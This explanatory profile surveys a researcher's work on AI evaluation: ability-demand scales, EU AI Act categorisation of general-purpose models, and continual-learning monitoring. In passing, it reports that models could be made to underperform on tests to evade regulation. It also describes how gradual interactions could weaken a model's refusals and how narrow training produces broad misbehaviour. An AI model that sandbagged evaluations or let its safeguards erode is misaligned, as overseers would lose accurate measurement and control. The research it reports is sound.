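These results are a baseline from 2024 models, including GPT-4o. The assessors used only the text of the question, and the researchers invited others to try using information from inside the LLM. They also released the results for each question, so others can build an assessor without first paying to run dozens of LLMs.

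### Six traditions of AI evaluation

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) surveys more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and sorts them into six traditions. Pacchiardi shares first authorship with Burden and Tešić, and Hernández-Orallo is the fourth author. The survey appeared at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

They left out research on a system's inner workings. For each paper, they recorded what the evaluators wanted to know, what methods they used and which discipline they came from.

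| Tradition | What evaluators do | A main weakness | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on standard tests | Test questions can end up in training data | 72 |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system thinks | Findings from narrow tests are hard to combine | 18 |
| Construct-oriented | Infer underlying abilities from test results | Theories of human psychology may not fit AI | 15 |
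| Evals | Look for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Finding no fault doesn't prove safety | 13 |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Seek guarantees about worst cases | It requires a deep understanding of the system | 10 |
| Real-world impact | Measure effects on users, often in trials | Studies are slow compared with AI development | 4 |

Benchmarking accounts for 57 per cent of the sample, though a few papers count under two headings. That figure isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field, because the researchers chose the papers themselves and looked for variety. They acknowledge that their selection may be biased and that raters can disagree about where a paper belongs.

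In the survey, Burden and colleagues point out that people in different traditions use the same words for different things. An AI developer may run a "capability evaluation" to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release, while a company that buys AI may run one to find out whether the model can do a certain job. They note that the EU AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks. They recommend combining methods from several traditions, which they found uncommon except among leading developers, who use both benchmarks and evals.

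### Rating tasks by what they demand

The general-scales paper takes the construct-oriented approach and returns to the problem that had defeated the earlier assessors, predicting success on unfamiliar kinds of task. The earlier assessors described a question by its embedding, whose numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Zhou and colleagues instead describe it by the abilities it requires. Their method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales:

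- 11 cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds.
- 5 cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science.
- 2 cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the task is and how much of it there is.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". For example, in one story Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. The amount of work has its own scale so that it isn't confused with the skill required. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, though they require no more skill at arithmetic.

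Each scale has a written guide with examples at every level. An LLM uses the guides to rate each question, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. For the preprint, they collected 289,944 ratings of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then ran 15 LLMs on the questions, plotted how often each LLM succeeded at each level of demand, and used the curves to estimate its ability on every scale.

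Suppose an LLM has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The LLM will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the LLM's ability is only 2. An average score would not explain this failure. For actual predictions, the researchers recommend an assessor trained on the ratings, which is more accurate than comparing abilities and demands directly.

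These assessors predicted success better than assessors that used embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The result bears on the question left open in *100 instances is all you need*. If a better description of the task improves prediction, at least some of the apparent unpredictability came from the assessors' inputs rather than from the LLMs.

The ratings also showed that many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to test, or required other abilities as well. The LLMs' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds. Those models have since been superseded, so their ability profiles are out of date, but the scales have no fixed maximum and can be applied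 to stronger systems.

Pacchiardi is the second of the preprint's 25 authors, after Lexin Zhou. He is also second on the version that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* under the same title, with one more author. Cambridge and Microsoft credit the study differently. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes it as led by Cambridge, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* page presents it as the work of Microsoft researchers with Princeton and Valencia. Zhou has been affiliated with all four institutions.

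The business school also says the study resolved the debate over whether AI can reason, by showing that the two sides relied on tests of very different difficulty. That difference explains why the scores conflicted, but it doesn't show whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from a cue in the question, which was the problem discussed in the Clever Hans paper. The scale for unusual tasks helps identify answers a model may have memorised, but memorisation is only one kind of shortcut.

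The scales can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, with ratings by GPT-4o, to choose small subsets of benchmarks. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the general-scales authors is most interested in extending the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Does an LLM have 18 abilities?

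One objection is that 18 scales are far too many. Some researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain many correlated scores, and concluded that LLMs have only one to three underlying capabilities. Hernández-Orallo himself co-wrote a 2023 study that found three.

The ADeLe team replies in its *ADELE technical blog* that these analyses use too narrow a range of benchmarks, in one case mostly reasoning and mathematics. The team also considers the claim that LLMs have so few capabilities inconsistent with the claim that they are "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others. It prefers to define abilities in advance and then measure them.

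The point about narrow benchmarks is good, but it doesn't establish that there are 18 separate abilities. The preprint reports only moderate correlations between the scales, but those correlations show how demands vary from task to task, while factor analysis uses how scores vary from model to model. Two demands can be quite different even if every new model gets better at meeting both. A more relevant finding is that knowledge grows mainly with model size, while reasoning also improves when a model works step by step. This supports a distinction between at least two groups of abilities, which is compatible with the lower counts.

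## What has he worked on since 2025 in EU regulation and on systems that keep learning?

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, so someone has to decide which models qualify. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the definition includes no test for either. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts to work on this and related problems. It announced six studies from the pool on 14 October 2025, two of which Pacchiardi wrote with Burden, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo. Both carry a notice that they don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

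### When is a model general-purpose?

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, treat generality as competence across several kinds of thinking. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, which draws on a standard theory of human intelligence, and keep the four domains they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, such as finding the items in a text that meet certain criteria
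- comprehension and compositional expression, meaning understanding ideas and expressing them
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from a few examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They acknowledge that a different selection may be defensible. They score a model in each domain using ADeLe, the method that rates tasks by the abilities required. The score is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. When they measure one domain at a given level, they discard questions that demand a higher level in another domain. This prevents a model from getting a low score for arithmetic because it misunderstood a difficult text.

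The researchers also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3. Checking this directly at level 5 would require on the order of 100,000 participants, so they suggest testing people on easier tasks and extrapolating. The model scores they report use ADeLe's existing levels.

A regulator then has to decide from these scores whether a model is general-purpose, for example by averaging them and setting a threshold. Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. Its arithmetic mean is 4, its geometric mean is about 3.3 and its harmonic mean is 2.5. With a threshold of 3, the model counts as general-purpose under the first two averages but not under the harmonic mean, which penalises a weak domain most.

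Burden and colleagues compared the averages on 15 LLMs, including these five:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The choice of average made little difference because most models were about as strong in one domain as in another. The threshold mattered far more. Under all three averages, eight of the 15 models qualified at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

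Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 4.0 matches most people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their own table, so it would just miss the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would miss it too, while a distilled model with about 14 billion parameters would pass. One of the Act's recitals suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. A threshold of 4.0 would be much narrower. The researchers leave the number to the authorities and recommend reviewing it periodically.

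They also consider requiring a model to pass in at least three of the four domains, but this has a similar problem, since changing the required number of passes changes the status of several models. Any such test also gives companies a reason to make their models underperform to avoid the Act's duties, so the researchers recommend controlled testing conditions. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, lists a version of the proposal as *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*.

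### When is a modified model a new one?

Companies often modify a model after releasing it, and other companies adapt it for their own products. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) look at how to measure whether a model's behaviour has changed enough for the law to treat it as a new model.

The direct way is to test both versions. The researchers propose scoring each in the same four domains and adding up the differences:

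d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o is the original model's score in a domain and a is the altered model's. Suppose a company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and later lowers its attention score by 0.5. The average score is unchanged, but d is 1.0. Measuring only the largest single change would give 0.5, the same as after the first modification. The researchers prefer the sum because it reflects successive changes.

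Another direct method uses a measure called CAPA to compare the two models' answers to individual questions. CAPA corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, but uses the models' agreement in place of accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, the models would both be right on 64 per cent of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1 per cent, so chance agreement is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71.

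Two models can have the same capability scores and still answer many questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability scores because breadth defines a GPAI model, and comparing answers across so many tasks would take a huge set of benchmarks. However, capability scores reveal little about propensities. A company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and leave its scores almost unchanged. The researchers recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring such changes to future work.

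Testing every modified model is expensive, so they also consider proxies, such as the computing power, money or data that went into the modification. But the same amount of computing can have very different effects. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, takes much less computing than retraining the whole model, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The researchers therefore want experiments on each common method before anyone relies on a proxy. For example, one could store the weights of several models at lower and lower numerical precision, measure how much their capability scores change, and check whether the precision predicts the change. They describe this experiment but don't report having run it.

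They set no threshold for either approach. They think the choice is mainly a matter of policy and law, and they didn't have data on how many modified models each possible threshold would catch.

### What the Commission adopted

The experts contributed while the Commission was preparing its guidelines on GPAI models, which it published on 18 July 2025, before the Joint Research Centre announced the studies. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines aren't binding but set out the interpretation the Commission will use in its enforcement.

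The guidelines set thresholds for computing power instead of using tests of capability. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute.

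The one-third rule applies only to these other companies. The law firm Orrick interprets the guidelines to mean that the original provider's later versions never count as new models (*EU Commission*, 2025). Pacchiardi and colleagues, by contrast, had opened with the example of a provider developing a new version of its own model, and argued that a test based on behaviour shouldn't depend on how the change came about.

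Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on a set of tests. But the one-third rule is the kind of proxy that Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted to validate first, and it would miss a modification that removes a model's safeguards using little compute. Their preferred comparison could also miss such a change, because it measures only capabilities.

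### Three ways to keep learning

The study of modified models also considers models that learn while in use. The Act allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to describe and assess future changes in advance, and if later learning causes only those changes, it doesn't count as a substantial modification. To do the same for a GPAI model, a provider would need to know the most that a given amount of further training could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and his co-authors knew of no technique for working this out and doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

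In 2026, Pacchiardi and 12 co-authors proposed trying to forecast such changes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning:

- **In-context:** the system uses what happened earlier in a conversation, but only until the conversation ends.
- **Storage-based:** the system saves information, such as notes about a user, and can use it in later conversations.
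- **Parameter-based:** experience changes the system's own parameters, such as the weights of its neural network.

If a user tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, for example, an in-context learner can adjust its answers for the rest of the conversation. A storage-based learner can store this fact for later conversations, and a parameter-based learner can change its weights. The first two kinds are already widely used, while the third is mostly a subject of research.

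In the study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and his co-authors had argued that conversation history and memory don't change a model, only the input it receives. The two positions are compatible because the 2026 paper is about whole AI systems, which include the memory as well as the model. But this leaves a gap for regulators, because a chatbot's behaviour could change considerably through its memory without anyone modifying the underlying model.

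This is a position paper. It argues for a way of evaluating AI and reports no experiment of its own.

### Why testing at release is not enough

The authors describe everything that experience can change in a system, including its conversation history, memories and weights, as its state, z. The system draws its answer to an input x from the distribution

p(· | z, x)

In a frozen system, z never changes, so a given question always produces the same distribution of answers. If the system learns, that distribution depends on the system's history, so two copies can come to behave differently because they have had different users.

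The system's state is far too large to evaluate directly, so Pacchiardi and his co-authors summarise it in a behavioural profile of capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe a person by traits rather than a full life history. The profile changes as the system learns, and a test at release measures only the start of that trajectory.

A coding assistant that works with a security researcher might become skilled at breaking into systems. An attacker might use a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons to weaken a model's refusals. Developers calibrate their post-release monitors on the released version, which may no longer resemble the system in use. They also can't run a full set of tests after every update if each user's copy learns separately.

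The evidence for these dangers is strongest for in-context learning, where researchers have seen long conversations weaken capabilities and safeguards. For the other levels, Pacchiardi and colleagues rely mainly on analogies with one-off training. In one case, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. In another, researchers including Owain Evans found that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made models misbehave more broadly. These cases show that training can have unexpected side effects, but they don't show how often gradual learning in ordinary use would cause them.

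### Sandboxes and predictive monitors

The authors want evaluators to test a system before release by putting it through many long series of interactions in a sandbox, a controlled test environment. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. They would pause its learning at regular intervals to test its capabilities and propensities. The results would show which profiles the system can reach and how often it reaches them.

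The same data could train a predictive monitor. Each training example would contain the system's state at one point, the interactions that followed, and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. Once the system was in use, the monitor would forecast how the system's behaviour would change, estimate the forecast's uncertainty, and warn if the system was becoming unpredictable. The authors cite a similar 2025 study of in-context learning, which used a Bayesian model to predict how an LLM's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in a conversation.

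Forecasts fail if tiny differences between two systems grow quickly. In a chaotic system, an initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ is positive. Suppose the difference doubles with every session. A difference of 0.001 then grows to about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten more. This is why weather forecasts become unreliable after a while, and Pacchiardi had worked with a chaotic weather model in his doctorate. Whether AI systems that learn behave this way is unknown, but the authors consider it plausible.

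The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, meaning patterns of behaviour that it settles into and may not leave. Every run in the sandbox could end in a harmless attractor while a rare series of inputs leads to a dangerous one. If one series in 10,000 did so, 1,000 realistic sandbox runs would miss the dangerous attractor about 90 per cent of the time, yet about 100 of a million copies in use would reach it. An attacker could also search for such inputs.

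Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing today's systems to find out how serious these problems are, then designing systems that avoid them. Developers could use an update rule that brings slightly different states closer together. This would make behaviour easier to predict, but it would also tend to erase the effects of early experience, which users may want the system to remember. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause and reverse its learning when a monitor raises an alarm. These measures would be voluntary, and the authors leave their connection to regulation for later work.

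### Two objections

One alternative view the authors discuss is that no general-purpose system that keeps learning can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They reply that this is hard to judge without evidence, which their programme would supply. But as they explain elsewhere in the paper, a single pair of diverging runs can demonstrate chaos, while no number of well-behaved runs can rule it out. Sandbox tests could therefore support the objection, but refuting it would take a mathematical guarantee about a particular design. The programme could still be useful without such a guarantee, since a forecast that works for a few sessions may give a developer time to intervene.

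The authors argue that existing tools, such as filters that block harmful outputs, are not enough because they will miss new capabilities and propensities or detect them too late. This is convincing for harm that builds up over many outputs that each look harmless. It is less convincing when a single recognisable output is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, because a filter can block that output however the system learned to produce it. Developers could also keep updating their filters. The authors offer no data comparing updated filters with predictive monitors, and they would keep filters as one layer of defence.

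The paper has had some attention from other AI safety researchers. A 2026 online forum essay cites the paper's three levels as one way to define milestones in continual learning, and includes the sandboxes and monitors in a list of project ideas. The essayists say they haven't thought enough about whether the two obstacles can be overcome, and they don't plan to carry out the projects themselves. They also write that continual learning largely doesn't exist yet in LLMs, although two of the three levels already do. The essay isn't evidence that anyone has tried the paper's methods.

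### A benchmark for data science

Pacchiardi has also been working on a more conventional kind of evaluation, a benchmark of how well LLM agents do data science. Agents are systems that can carry out tasks in several steps, for example by writing and running code. Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke lead the project. Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, recommended a gift of $517,693 over two years for it. The award dates from July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*, and came from a call for benchmarks on consequential real-world tasks.

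The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said in an advertisement for a research assistant that some tasks would come from university courses and that the team would develop others with industry professionals. The assistant would also help set the grading criteria and build agents to provide baseline results. The post was due to end on 30 September 2026.

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveys existing tools for evaluating AI assistants and agents in data science. It is unclear whether the team has published the benchmark or any results from it.

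### His current post

An older version of Pacchiardi's website gives his title as Research Associate, so he has since moved up to Assistant Research Professor. The Institute for Technology and Humanity staff page that lists the newer title has a 2026 copyright notice but no exact date. The continual learning paper also gives Cambridge as his affiliation, and it dates from 18 May 2026 or later because it cites a source accessed that day. Its acknowledgements name Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the funder of Pacchiardi's work.
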